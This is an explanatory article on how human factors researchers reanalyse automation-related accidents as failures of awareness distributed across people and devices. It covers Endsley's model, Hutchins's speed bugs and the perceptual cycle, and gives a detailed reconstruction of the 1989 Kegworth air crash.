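# Automation accidents reanalysed as failures of distributed awareness

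## Situation awareness in people and in systems

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening around a task, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The idea belongs to human factors, or ergonomics, the field that studies how people work with machines and one another. Researchers began with pilots in the 1980s and have since applied it to air traffic controllers, medical teams, power-station crews and car drivers.

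Situation awareness matters a good deal when automation does part of the work, because the operator (the person at the controls or supervising the automation) may have to take over from an autopilot within seconds. To do that well, they need to know what the aircraft or car is doing and why the automation can no longer handle the situation. When a takeover goes wrong and people die, official investigators often conclude that the operator had lost situation awareness. A group of human factors researchers, including Neville Stanton and Paul Salmon, has reanalysed such accidents using a different theory, in which the awareness a task needs is distributed across people, displays and machines, and fails in the exchanges between them. The older and still dominant theory treats awareness as something in an individual's mind.

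### Endsley's three levels

Mica Endsley, an American engineer, gave the standard definition of situation awareness in 1988, which has three levels. At Level 1 a person perceives the things around them that matter to the task, at Level 2 understands what those things mean, and at Level 3 projects what they will do in the near future.

Suppose a driver on a motorway wants to move into the next lane while another car is in the blind spot, the area beside and behind that the mirrors do not cover. To be aware in Endsley's sense, the driver must notice the other car (Level 1), understand that it occupies the space the driver wants (Level 2) and foresee that changing lanes will cause a collision (Level 3). A driver who never notices the car cannot reach the other two levels. Some cars have a sensor that monitors the blind spot and lights a lamp in the wing mirror when something is there. Banks,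 Plant and Stanton, in *Driver error or designer error*, use the example of a driver and such a warning to show how a machine can make up for what a person does not see.

*Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) expanded the definition into a full model of how people make decisions in changing conditions. The main limits in the model are how much a person can attend to and hold in working memory. By February 2016 the paper had 2,253 citations, more than any other on the subject, according to *State-of-Science*, a review by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues. People do not have to go through the model's levels in order, and Endsley has tried to correct the impression that they do, which comes from the numbering. Projection can come first. For example, a driver who expects traffic to close up behind will look harder for it.

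Researchers often test this kind of awareness by stopping a simulation, asking the operator about the state of the task and scoring the answers against the actual state. The method assumes that there is a correct picture of the situation and that a good operator has it in mind.

### "Loss of situation awareness" as a cause

Authors rarely used the phrase "situation awareness" before 1988. Within a decade, official reports were citing a lack of it as a cause of fatal accidents. On 20 December 1995, American Airlines flight 965 flew into a mountain on its approach to Cali, in Colombia. One of the pilots had entered the letter R into the flight computer, believing that it stood for a radio beacon called Rozo. In the computer, R stood for another beacon, Romeo, so the aircraft turned off its course towards Bogotá. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Cali Accident Report* (2022), which republishes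 the Colombian authority's report, has a section of analysis headed "Situational Awareness". It lists the crew's "lack of situational awareness" about their vertical path, the terrain and the position of the beacons as one of four probable causes.

The Colombian investigators listed as contributing factors software that removed intermediate points from the display when a pilot selected a direct route, and beacon names in the computer that did not match the published charts. But one of the remedies focused on the pilots. In 1996 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked for guidance on training pilots to recognise cues that they lack situation awareness.

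In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2015) objected that researchers count instances of lost awareness and then treat them as causes. He also objected that practitioners are now accused, in court cases and inquests as well as in investigations, of having lost awareness.

Investigators still use the phrase "loss of situation awareness". On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* first lists the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach and its failure to act on warnings. It lists "the tower team's loss of situation awareness" further down, as an additional causal factor. *On The NTSB Final Report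 on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) gave Congress the reasoning behind that item, using Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness, including its levels. One controller was working the airplane and helicopter positions together and had 12 aircraft on frequency about 90 seconds before the collision. The Board concluded that combining the positions had increased the controller's workload and reduced the controller's awareness. Investigators who use the phrase can therefore also explain the loss by working conditions, but they still describe awareness as something that people had, or should have had, in mind.

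### Hutchins's cockpit

The rival account grew out of distributed cognition, a theory that the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins developed in the 1990s. Hutchins pointed out that in skilled work, much of the storing and transforming of information happens on paper, on dials and in talk between colleagues. Psychologists had long described thinking as these same processes taking place inside a person's head. On Hutchins's account, explaining how a number is remembered in a cockpit requires studying the pilots and instruments together, rather than one pilot's memory.

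In Hutchins's best-known example, the crew of an airliner descending to land must slow it in stages and move the flaps and slats at each stage to change the shape of the wing. If speed and wing shape do not match, the wing comes under too much stress. In the case Stanton and colleagues retell in their review, the aircraft slows from 245 knots to 227, then 177, 152 and 128. The right speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so the pilots cannot memorise one set. Before the descent they work out the weight, look up the speeds in a booklet and slide four small pointers, called speed bugs, to the matching places on the rim of the airspeed dial. After that, they only have to compare the needle with the next bug.

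If a researcher stopped such a flight and asked the pilots for the four speeds, they probably could not give them. They would know the order of the flap and slat settings, because it is the same on every approach, but the speeds are on the dial. A memory test would rate these pilots' awareness as poor, even though they are flying a correct approach. A driver with a blind-spot lamp is in a similar position. A moment before the lamp lights, the driver could not say whether there is a car alongside, although the sensor may already have registered one.

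### The 2006 proposal

In 2006, Stanton, Stewart and colleagues proposed in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* that situation awareness belongs primarily to the whole system that performs a task, a view called distributed situation awareness. They defined this awareness as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system". Some of that knowledge is in people and some is in devices. Knowledge becomes activated when the task requires it, so the system's awareness changes from moment to moment as the work proceeds.

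Stanton and colleagues give the example of a fire crew. A handheld gas analyser measures the fumes in a building, compares the level with a threshold and displays a warning. The fire-fighter carrying it reads the meter, judges that the level is dangerous and decides to get out. The incident commander, outside, has not been told about the gas, but sees the fire-fighter pause in the doorway, concludes that the crew is at risk and orders everyone back to the vehicles. Stanton and colleagues suggest that Endsley's levels might be divided along this chain, with the analyser perceiving, the fire-fighter comprehending and the commander projecting. In the motorway example, the sensor likewise covers Level 1 for the blind spot, and the driver covers Levels 2 and 3 on seeing the lamp.

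In this theory, an agent is any person or device that receives, holds or passes on information in the system. In the example from Banks and colleagues, the driver is Agent 1 and the blind-spot warning is Agent 2. Calling a device an agent does not imply that it is conscious. When Stanton and colleagues ascribed some awareness to a gas analyser, they meant at least that such devices are "holders of contextually-relevant information". But the usage is controversial, and Endsley is among those who reject it.

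Agents are linked by transactions, which are exchanges that change what the receiver knows or does. Salmon, Walker and Stanton, in *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure*, stress that a transaction includes the effect on the receiving agent as well as the communication of information. On the motorway, a transaction between two devices takes place when the sensor sends a signal to the lamp. A transaction between a device and a person follows when the driver sees the lamp light and stays in lane. If the driver is looking at a phone, the lamp still lights, but no transaction with the driver takes place because the driver learns nothing from it. Accident researchers sort failed exchanges into four kinds: absent, inappropriate, incomplete and misunderstood.

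Stanton and colleagues argued that the links between agents matter more than the agents themselves. A system may contain every fact it needs and still fail if the agent that has to act on a fact is not the one that has it. It also helps if agents know where in the system to find information, which the 2006 paper calls "meta-SA". The driver does not need to know what is in the blind spot at every moment, but should know to check the lamp in the mirror. Agents can also compensate for one another. The blind-spot warning can alert a driver to a vehicle the driver has not seen, and a driver who looks over a shoulder can catch a motorcycle that the sensor has missed.

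### Compatible and shared awareness

Before 2006, researchers who studied teams had mostly extended Endsley's model from one person to several. In this view, each team member has their own area of awareness, and shared awareness is the common understanding of the situation that members need where their duties overlap.

Stanton and colleagues doubted that agents should all aim for the same awareness. Agents have different jobs, so they need different knowledge that fits together, which Stanton and colleagues call compatible awareness. Two pilots may hear the same instruction from air traffic control, but the one flying uses it to steer and the one monitoring uses it to check the instruments and handle the radio. The 2006 paper draws on exercises in a simulated operations room of a Royal Navy frigate, where a commanding officer needed a broad view of many things and a crew member tracking a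 target needed a detailed view of a few. Giving everyone the whole picture would take extra communication, which Stanton and colleagues proposed can do harm by bringing up knowledge the task does not need, delaying action and emphasising the wrong exchanges.

A driver and a blind-spot warning system can work together while using different information. The sensor registers an object within a certain zone, while the driver thinks about lanes, gaps and the exit ahead. Neither could use the other's information, but the two are compatible as long as the driver takes the lamp to mean "do not move over". They become incompatible if dirt blocks the sensor and the driver takes the unlit lamp as proof that the lane is clear. The system and the driver are then each responding consistently to the information they have, but the combination can cause a collision.

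### What an official investigation is for

Nearly all the evidence for the reanalyses comes from official reports, which investigators write to explain an accident so that it does not happen again. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which sets the international rules for investigating air accidents, makes prevention the sole objective and rules out apportioning blame or liability. In the United States, the NTSB must establish the facts, circumstances and "cause or probable cause" of civil aviation accidents and of certain road, rail and water accidents, as Homendy explained to Congress. The Board can recommend changes but cannot prosecute anyone, and US law bars the use of its report in civil suits for damages.

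A finding of probable cause is an explanation of why an accident happened. It may name an action, a badly placed route or a missing procedure, and often names several things at once, as the Washington finding does. Legal fault is a court's verdict, reached under its own rules of evidence and proof, that a particular person or organisation broke a legal duty.

In June 2007 a truck hit a passenger train at a level crossing near Kerang, in the Australian state of Victoria, and 11 people on the train died. Salmon, Walker and Stanton describe the aftermath in *Broken components versus broken systems*. The official investigators cleared the train, its crew, the truck, the road and the crossing's warning devices of any causal role, and concluded that the truck driver had not responded in time to the warnings, "for reasons not determined". Prosecutors then charged the driver with culpable driving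 causing death, alleging a failure to keep a proper lookout. A jury acquitted the driver, but the verdict did not overturn the investigators' account of how the collision happened, because the jury was deciding whether the driver had committed a crime.

Most of the argument about awareness in systems rests on five accidents, each officially investigated. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. On 8 January 1989 a British Midland Boeing 737 crashed beside a motorway near Kegworth, in the English Midlands, and 47 people died. On 1 June 2009 Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged hit a tractor-trailer crossing a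 highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car under automated control struck and killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

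## How researchers reconstruct awareness from an accident report

Researchers use two main techniques to turn the text of an official report into an account of awareness. The first is to draw an awareness network, a diagram of the concepts in use during one phase of an event and the links between them. The second is to apply the perceptual cycle, a model of how a person's expectations, actions and surroundings affect one another.

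### Building an awareness network

Salmon and colleagues' simplest example has four concepts: pilot, plane, airspeed and airspeed indicator. Labelled lines between them represent how they are related, for instance that the pilot flies the plane and checks the indicator, and that the indicator shows the airspeed. A network for a real emergency can contain dozens of concepts.

For Air France 447, Salmon and colleagues used 16 pages of analysis from the official report and a translation of the cockpit voice recording. They divided the last part of the flight into three phases and drew a network for each, because the information in use changes during an event. The first phase ran from the aircraft's entry into a belt of storms near the equator until the autopilot disconnected. The second covered the pilots' initial response, and the third began when the captain returned from a rest break.

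Within each phase, the analysts looked for concepts and relationships between them. One sentence of the accident report describes a briefing in which the pilot at the controls mentioned the storm belt, turbulence and the choice of altitude. The analysts took four concepts from that sentence ("briefing", "turbulence", "flight level" and the initials of the storm belt) and drew lines from "briefing" to the other three.

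They then listed the missing concepts, which are things that, according to the report, the crew or the cockpit systems should have known and did not. One of the sentences they used concerns the pilot not flying, whose job was to monitor. The investigators wrote that this pilot did not consider a warning relevant, and they named three things of which the pilot was "not necessarily aware". Each became a missing concept:

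- The pilot flying was making large nose-up inputs, which increased the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The analysts recorded the pilot flying's control inputs as missing.
- The aircraft was near a limit of its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly safely. They recorded its proximity to that limit.
- The flight computers had switched to "alternate law", a mode in which they no longer protected the aircraft against stalling. They recorded the mode change.

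This step loses the investigators' qualifier "not necessarily", because a concept is either listed or not. It also loses the order of events within a phase. The phase that includes this warning lasted about one minute and 37 seconds, and during it the pilot not flying read the change to alternate law aloud from a screen. The change therefore appears in that phase's network both as a concept in use and as a missing one. A reader who sees only the list of missing concepts might conclude that the pilot never learned of the change.

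A concept can be missing because no agent in the system has it, or because the agent that needs it does not. The control inputs are an example of the second case, since the pilot flying was making them and the aircraft was responding to them. To tell these cases apart, analysts check which people and devices in the network had access to each concept. If none did, the system may need a new sensor or source of advice. If at least one did, the problem is getting the concept to the agent that needed it.

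Salmon and colleagues also checked one another's work. One analyst drew the networks and refined them with a second, and a third drew a separate set from the same report. All three then met to settle their differences. They had disagreed more about missing concepts than about concepts in use, which is unsurprising because listing what was missing requires judging what the crew needed to know.

### Four ways an exchange can fail

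Salmon and colleagues used the four kinds of transaction failure to identify what went wrong between the agents, because a list of missing concepts does not show this. The table below defines each kind, with examples in which a parent leaves a child who is allergic to nuts with a babysitter.

| Transaction failure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The situation required an exchange, but no agent started it. | The parent does not mention the allergy. |
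| Inappropriate | An agent started an exchange, but its content was wrong. | The parent tells the babysitter that the allergy is to milk. |
| Incomplete | An agent started the right exchange but did not deliver all the information required. | The parent mentions the nut allergy but not the emergency injector in the child's bag. |
| Misunderstood | The receiver misunderstood the information. | The parent says "no nuts", and the babysitter thinks that peanut butter is fine. |

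An absent transaction is an exchange that should have happened and did not, or one that would have helped but that no procedure or display provided for. For example, if a babysitting agency's checklist has no question about allergies, an analyst can code an absent transaction even though everyone followed the checklist. The category is therefore useful for finding gaps in a design, but it is prone to hindsight bias, because someone who knows how an accident ended can nearly always think of another message that would have prevented it.

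Some failures fit two categories. Suppose the parent sends a correct and complete text message about the allergy, but the babysitter's phone is on silent and the babysitter never reads it. The parent started an exchange, so by the strict definition it was not absent. But the message changed nothing the babysitter knew or did, so no transaction took place. If the babysitter instead glanced at the screen and took the message for a thank-you, the exchange was misunderstood. An analyst with only the phone records cannot tell whether the babysitter missed the message or misread it.

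The stall warning on Air France 447 raises the same problem, because it sounded many times and the pilots never referred to it. Salmon and colleagues coded it as "misunderstood", though they doubted that the pilots were ever aware of the stall. If the pilots never noticed the sound, "absent" would arguably be the better code. The choice affects the remedy, because pilots who don't notice a warning need a more noticeable one, while pilots who notice but misread it need better training or a clearer message.

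The four kinds came from this study and similar earlier ones, and Salmon and colleagues call for further work to test and validate them.

### Schemata and the perceptual cycle

An awareness network can show that a warning was present in the cockpit, but not why an experienced pilot would disregard it. To explain such behaviour, researchers use the idea of a schema, a mental template built from experience that guides what a person expects, looks for and does. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett popularised the idea in the 1930s with research that found people reconstruct their memories and distort them to fit what they already know.

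*Investigations into Aeronautical Decision Making using the Perceptual Cycle Model* (Plant, 2015) gives the example of eating in a restaurant. Regular diners know that in any restaurant they will sit down, read a menu and order. This general knowledge is a lasting template, or "genotype schema". When they walk into a particular restaurant, the template becomes active and produces expectations about that visit. Researchers call this activation a "phenotype schema". They cannot observe either schema directly, but they can infer the active one from what a person says and does.

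In 1976, the psychologist Ulric Neisser described schemata as part of a loop, the perceptual cycle. A schema directs a person's actions, those actions expose the person to information, and that information confirms or revises the schema. Plant gives the example of a pilot lowering the landing gear. The pilot's schema for the approach includes a descent of about 1,000 feet a minute and sets an expectation of when the gear should go down. If the aircraft is descending at that rate, this information supports the schema. If it is descending faster or slower and the pilot does not adjust in time, the same schema leads the pilot to lower the gear at the wrong moment.

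To apply the cycle to an accident report, Plant first decides whether to draw it for one person, a whole crew or something larger. Plant then cuts the text into short segments and codes each one as schema, action or world. In Plant's coding, a pilot's belief that an engine was on fire is schema, shutting an engine down is action, and the noise and shuddering the pilot could hear and feel are world. Finally, Plant arranges the coded segments around the loop to show how each decision made sense to the person at the time.

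"World" includes information that was available but that the operator did not use, so an analyst can use the cycle to record a gauge that nobody looked at. But the three categories are very broad. In *The development of the Schema-Action-World (SAW) taxonomy for understanding decision making*, researchers interviewed 20 helicopter pilots about emergencies they had handled, cut the transcripts into 904 segments and divided the three categories into 28 subtypes.

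Critics say that schema theory is vague and that schemata are hard to measure. Plant replies that researchers can infer them from interviews and observed behaviour. This is more convincing when the pilot is alive to explain what they expected. When the operator has died, an analyst may have to infer the expectation from the action it is supposed to explain. Banks and colleagues drew a perceptual cycle for the driver killed at Williston, and they acknowledge that it rests on their own inferences from official reports and cannot be validated.

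### Norman's schema errors

The schemata that guide skilled action can also misdirect it. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents, in most of which people did something they had not intended. In Norman's account, a person forms an intention, which activates the schemata for carrying it out, and the right conditions then trigger each schema. Errors can occur at each of these steps.

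A person who misreads a situation can form the wrong intention. One man, for example, heard his office phone ring, picked up the receiver and bellowed "Come in". Norman was especially interested in mode errors, in which someone acts as though a machine were in a different mode. Most of his examples came from computers, such as typing text into an editor that was waiting for commands, but he noted that aircraft autopilots also have modes.

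In faulty activation, an unwanted schema becomes active or the right one fades. Norman quotes William James's story of absent-minded people who go to their bedroom to dress for dinner, begin to undress and end up in bed. In faulty triggering, the schema is active but is triggered at the wrong time or not at all. A runner counting steps planned to say "Good morning" to a woman on the path, but she said it first and the runner answered "Thirty-three".

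Later researchers have changed this scheme. Banks and colleagues list Norman's three errors as activating the wrong schema, failing to activate the right one and triggering an active one faultily. Their version divides faulty activation in two and has no separate category for errors of intention, where Norman put mode errors. Norman set aside mistakes in decision-making and problem-solving, but accident researchers have used the classes to explain pilots' deliberate decisions. This extension is reasonable because both slips and deliberate decisions can involve misreading a situation, but evidence from everyday slips, such as throwing a shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, gives it only limited support.

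### When one agent's action is another's information

Neisser's cycle describes one person, but most of these accidents involved several people and a lot of equipment. Plant extended it to a team by interviewing the four members of a search-and-rescue helicopter crew about a fault on a training flight. The helicopter was hovering at 40 feet, with one crew member out on the winch above a boat, when an amber light warned the pilots about the oil temperature in one engine, which had risen into the red.

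Both pilots had the same information but different schemata for interpreting it. The pilot flying had learned in training that a red reading meant one minute of flight before the engine had to be shut down. The pilot not flying had seen the same warning a few weeks earlier, thought it was probably spurious, and said so. That remark became part of the information the pilot flying had, but the pilot flying still followed the training. The crew brought their colleague back on board, and the oil cooled once the helicopter moved forward, so they could fly the seven minutes back to base.

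In the team version of the cycle, one agent's action becomes information in another agent's world. The winch operator, who could see below the aircraft when the pilot flying could not, described the scene aloud, and the pilot flying used the description to hold position. These connections were hard to see when Plant drew a separate loop for each crew member, so Plant drew the team version as a network and marked each item as schema, action or world, with the initials of the people it belonged to.

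Plant also counted the links between items. Of the 123 in the incident, 76 followed the direction of Neisser's cycle, from world to schema to action and back to world. Another 29 ran the opposite way, and 18 of those went straight from world to action. For example, when the crew member on the winch came back through the door, the winch operator called "safe, safe, safe", apparently without thinking about it. Plant had found the same pattern in interviews with other helicopter pilots and attributes it to well-practised skill. Neisser's original cycle has no direct link from world to action, so analysts who use it may attribute more thought to an expert's automatic response than the expert gave it.

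Banks and colleagues include a machine as one of the agents in the team version. A car's display shows the driver what the automation is doing, and the car detects whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. It is less clear what should count as a schema in a machine, and Plant left the perceptual cycles of devices to future research.

### What each technique can show

An awareness network of the helicopter's cockpit would include the amber light and the oil temperature, which both pilots had access to. It would not show that one pilot expected an engine shutdown and the other a false alarm. The perceptual cycle shows that difference, and can also explain why people with the right information in front of them still did the wrong thing.

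The perceptual cycle is weaker on information that never reached the person it describes. A cycle drawn for one pilot can show that the pilot lacked a fact, but researchers have to look at the rest of the system to find out whether a colleague or a computer had it. An awareness network covers people and devices, so it can show that a fact was on board and which agents lacked it. Because it treats people and devices alike, it can also record a failure between two devices before any person was involved.

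Some researchers draw further networks of the same event. Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork, or EAST, uses three: a task network showing the jobs and their order, a social network showing which agents communicate with each other, and an information network showing what information the agents use and pass on. Awareness networks are information networks. In a later study of rescue crews, Plant combined the two techniques by coding the items in an information network as schema, action or world.

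## Kegworth, 1989: information on board that did not reach the pilots

The pilots of a British Midland airliner that crashed near Kegworth had shut down a healthy engine and tried to land using a damaged one. A gauge in front of them showed which engine was damaged, and many people in the cabin had seen flames coming from that engine. *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990) sets out the findings of the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB).

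### From the broken blade to the motorway

The aircraft left Heathrow for Belfast at 7.52 pm on 8 January 1989 with 118 passengers and eight crew. The first officer was flying. Thirteen minutes later, as the aircraft climbed through 28,300 feet, the outer part of one fan blade in the left engine broke off through metal fatigue. The fan was now badly out of balance, and the engine had repeated compressor stalls, in which the airflow through it broke down. Blade tips rubbed against their seals and gave off fumes, which entered the air conditioning because its air comes from the engines. The pilots felt the airframe shudder and smelled burning, but no fire warning sounded.

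The commander disconnected the autopilot, took the controls and asked which engine was causing the trouble. "It's the le... it's the right one," the first officer answered. Nineteen seconds after the vibration began, the commander said to throttle it back, and the first officer closed the right throttle. The shuddering stopped within two seconds.

It was a coincidence that the left engine stopped stalling when the pilots closed the right throttle. Just before closing it, they had switched off the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically. The autothrottle had just reduced the left engine's power setting, and the engine recovered at that lower setting. Its vibration gauge still showed the maximum reading, and many passengers could still feel the vibration, but the pilots apparently could not. Trimble thought the accident would probably not have happened if the stalls had not stopped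 at that moment.

Throttling back the right engine was not dangerous in itself. Trimble considered it proper for pilots who cannot tell which engine is vibrating to reduce power on each in turn. But once the right engine was idling, the pilots could no longer check that it was healthy by comparing its readings with the left engine's. The commander ordered the shutdown 43 seconds after the vibration began, then held off, remarking that the engine seemed to be running all right. Radio calls to air traffic control and to the airline delayed the shutdown further. The first officer cut off the fuel after two minutes and seven seconds. The commander later recalled that the last of the smell and smoke then cleared, which seemed to confirm that the right engine had been the faulty one.

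The pilots diverted to East Midlands Airport, about five nautical miles away. During the descent the left engine ran at low power and seemed normal apart from some vibration. The pilots were busy with checklists and radio calls, and the first officer spent two minutes trying to program the flight computer for an airport they had not planned to use. About seven and a half minutes after the vibration began, the commander started to review what had happened, asking, "Now what indications did we actually get?" Air traffic control interrupted with a new heading, and the commander did not return to the question.

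At 8.20 pm the commander increased power on the left engine, and its vibration gauge went back to maximum. Less than four minutes later, 2.4 nautical miles from the runway and 900 feet above the ground, the engine abruptly lost power. The broken piece of blade had probably lodged in the lining of the intake and then shaken loose into the fan. The first officer could not restart the right engine. The aircraft hit a field and then the embankment of the M1 motorway, about 900 metres short of the runway. The crash killed 47 people and seriously injured 74 others.

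### Who and what had the evidence

The main engine instruments displayed the fault for 22 seconds. The left engine's fan speed swung between 99 and 74 per cent, while every reading for the right engine stayed steady. Trimble suggested that the first officer may have looked at the instruments during a lull of about six seconds between surges. The first officer had also been flying the aircraft until a few seconds earlier, so had been paying less attention to the engine instruments than a monitoring pilot would. After the accident, the first officer could not remember what had suggested that the right engine was at fault.

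The vibration gauges gave a clearer indication. The left engine's gauge reached its maximum within two seconds and stayed there for about three minutes, but neither pilot remembered seeing it. The display's design may be one reason. On this version of the 737, small lights had replaced the needles on the engine dials. The vibration pointer was a short lit bar on a small dial, and at maximum it sat close to a larger oil reading of the same colour. No warning light drew attention to the high vibration.

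The commander also said that they rarely looked at these gauges because they considered them unreliable. That was a fair view of older gauges, which picked up vibration from other sources, such as rough runways. Airlines had removed them from several types of aircraft, including the DC-9, which the commander had flown. The newer system filtered out vibration that did not match the speed of the engine's rotating parts, but the commander's 737 training had not drawn attention to this improvement. The pilots did have some notice that the gauges mattered, because British Midland had sent all its 737 pilots a copy of a procedure for high engine vibration that Boeing issued in March 1988.

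Many passengers, and three attendants seated at the back of the cabin, saw fire or sparks coming from the left engine. The commander then announced that the right engine had given trouble and was now shut down. Many of the passengers who had seen the fire were puzzled, but none of them mentioned the discrepancy to the cabin crew. Trimble thought this unsurprising. Passengers assume that pilots know the state of their aircraft, and these passengers may have thought "right" was a slip of the tongue.

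The three attendants said they had not heard the commander mention the right engine. They had no reason to doubt that the pilots' instruments were showing the fault, and cabin crew know that interrupting pilots in an emergency can distract them. Soon after the shutdown, the commander asked the flight service manager, who was in charge of the cabin, whether there had been smoke there, and the manager said there had. About a minute later the manager returned to say that the passengers were very panicky. Neither mentioned flames. Trimble does not list the manager among those who saw the fire, so word of it may have had to pass from the attendants to the manager before reaching the commander.

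Some of the evidence was on the ground, in the manufacturer's test data. The blade had cracked because the fan vibrated in a way that nobody had recognised during ground tests. After similar blades broke on two more 737-400s, engineers went back to the original data and found faint signs of this vibration.

### The accident as a network of exchanges

Griffin, Young and Stanton (2010), in *Investigating accident causation through information network modelling*, reanalysed the accident using EAST's network models. They concentrated on communication between agents and looked for those key to the accident. They argued generally that the risk in a complex system depends on the information flowing through it. If so, designers could identify the most important agents and pieces of information, and improve the flow between them before an accident happens.

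Kegworth suits this approach because several agents on board had the crucial fact. Trimble did not sort the exchanges into the four kinds of transaction failure, but the official account contains enough detail to do so:

| Exchange | What happened | Transaction failure |
|---|---|---|
| Left engine's vibration gauge to pilots | The gauge read maximum, but neither pilot took it in. | Absent, in the sense that the reading changed nothing the pilots knew or did |
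| First officer to commander | The first officer named the right engine. | Inappropriate |
| Rear attendants to pilots | The attendants did not report the flames. | Absent |
| Flight service manager to commander | The manager confirmed the smoke but did not mention flames. | Incomplete |
| Commander to passengers | The commander said that the right engine had failed. | Inappropriate, and perhaps misunderstood as a slip of the tongue |

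The announcement passed the pilots' mistaken belief to more than a hundred people, many of whom had seen evidence against it, while the pilots could still have tried to restart the right engine. But the people in the cabin had no routine for correcting the pilots. Trimble wrote that the accident could have been prevented if any of the attendants who saw the flames had taken the initiative, and added that airlines did not train cabin crew and pilots to work together in this way.

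The table does not show why the first officer named the right-hand engine, or why the commander believed it for the rest of the flight.

### Why the shutdown made sense to the pilots

Plant used the perceptual cycle to address these questions in an analysis first published with Stanton in 2012. Three colleagues also coded 33 segments of the official report and agreed with Plant on 80 to 86 per cent of them. The analysis follows the official report's list of contributing factors and treats the two pilots as a single unit.

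Much of the explanation concerns expectations carried over from earlier aircraft. The commander had more than 13,000 flying hours, but only 23 on the 737-400. According to Plant, the commander's schema for scanning the instruments left out the vibration gauges because the commander had learned from experience to distrust them. The maximum reading was displayed, but it could not correct the schema because the commander did not look for it.

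A second expectation concerned the air conditioning. The commander told investigators that the smoke had seemed to come forward from the passenger cabin. He suspected the right engine because he believed it supplied most of the cabin's air. According to Plant, that belief would have been correct for the previous version of the 737, but on the 737-400 the left engine also supplied some of the cabin's air.

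The shuddering then stopped when the pilots closed the right throttle, which appeared to confirm their diagnosis. Plant describes this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports an existing belief. Plant also explains why the pilots acted hastily, against their training. If they thought they recognised the problem, they had no reason to stop and work it out, and a practised response could follow almost automatically.

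The explanation for the vibration gauges is persuasive, since it matches what the commander said and the history of the older gauges. The explanation for the air conditioning is weaker. Trimble doubted that reasoning about the air conditioning could have influenced the commander much in the few seconds before he acted. The fumes were in the cockpit, and the commander did not learn of smoke in the cabin until after the shutdown. Trimble thought it more likely that the commander had accepted the first officer's answer. The commander's account may have been a sincere attempt to explain later a decision he had made for another reason.

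Plant also treated the pilots as one unit, which matters because the first officer named the right-hand engine. He had flown jet airliners for only six months and had no earlier jet experience that could have taught him to distrust vibration gauges. The commander's habits can help explain why nobody caught the error, but not why the first officer made it. Modelling each pilot's perceptual cycle separately would have made this gap easier to see.

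Plant also suggests that colleagues' low opinion of the new display may have influenced the pilots. The evidence is an AAIB survey in which 64 per cent of British Midland's pilots said that the display was not effective in drawing attention to rapid changes. But the AAIB carried out the survey in May and June 1989, when the airline's pilots already knew about the crash, so their answers are poor evidence of what they thought before it.

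### What the reanalyses add to the official findings

According to Trimble, the accident happened because the crew shut down the right engine after a blade had fractured in the left engine, which then lost thrust on the approach. Contributing factors included that the pilots reacted too soon and did not take in the instrument readings. Trimble attributed the wrong diagnosis to haste, not to any failure of the instruments to display the correct readings.

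But the official report does not put all the blame on the pilots. Trimble found that the instruments were accurate but hard to notice, and thought that the pilots would probably not have made the error if a warning light had identified the vibrating engine. Some other airliners, including the Boeing 757, already alerted their crews to high vibration. The British and American authorities had approved the new display in October 1988, apparently without thoroughly testing how well ordinary airline pilots could read it. British Midland had no simulator fitted with it, so a pilot might see abnormal readings on it for the first time in a real emergency.

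The investigators also explained why the pilots' behaviour was understandable. The checklists had one procedure for vibration and another for smoke, but none for both together. In simulators, nearly every engine problem ended with a shutdown, so the pilots did what they had practised. Trimble wrote that when the shuddering stopped, only "an exceptional crew" would have questioned whether their action was the cause.

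A similar failure on another flight also suggests that the problem was not limited to these two pilots. When a fan blade broke on a Dan Air 737-400, the commander reported that the main engine instruments appeared normal, although the flight recorder showed the readings falling rapidly. Tests found no fault that could account for the discrepancy, and Trimble left it unexplained. The commander may have overlooked a correct but inconspicuous display.

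Most of the facts in Plant's reanalysis, and much of the reasoning, are therefore already in the official report. Plant adds a single account of how the separate factors reinforced one another. An old expectation kept the commander from looking at the gauge that could have corrected it, and the apparent success of the first action removed the reason to look again. Plant also tries to explain the pilots' haste, which the official list of causes gives as a separate factor. Griffin and colleagues add a way of comparing all the agents on board, rather than starting with the pilots and working outwards.

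### Changes to displays, training and communication

The AAIB sent 31 safety recommendations to the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK regulator, without waiting for the final report. Three days after the crash, it asked the CAA to have the fire and vibration circuits on this family of aircraft checked for crossed left and right connections. Investigators found no such fault on the Kegworth aircraft. When the report came out on 18 October 1990, the transport secretary told Parliament that the CAA had already begun to respond to the recommendations, according to Hansard (1990).

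Some changes were under way by then. The engine's manufacturer redesigned the fan blades to prevent the damaging vibration. The emergency checklist for failure of both engines, which had covered restarting only the left one, was revised to cover either. British Midland gave its pilots more practice in handling broken fan blades, although its simulators could not yet produce heavy vibration and fumes together.

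Trimble recommended an alert to draw pilots' attention to a vibration gauge when it reached its maximum. Trimble also recommended that regulators test new instruments on ordinary airline pilots, using both normal and abnormal readings, before approving them. A third proposal was to fit cameras so that pilots could see the outside of their own aircraft. The CAA was sponsoring a trial of such a system. With one, the Kegworth pilots could have seen the flames without anyone having to tell them.

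Trimble also wanted pilots to practise with electronic displays in a simulator before using them in flight, and to learn what the vibration gauges could show. Their training had prepared them for known emergencies with set procedures, so Trimble asked the CAA to consider adding practice in making decisions when no procedure fitted.

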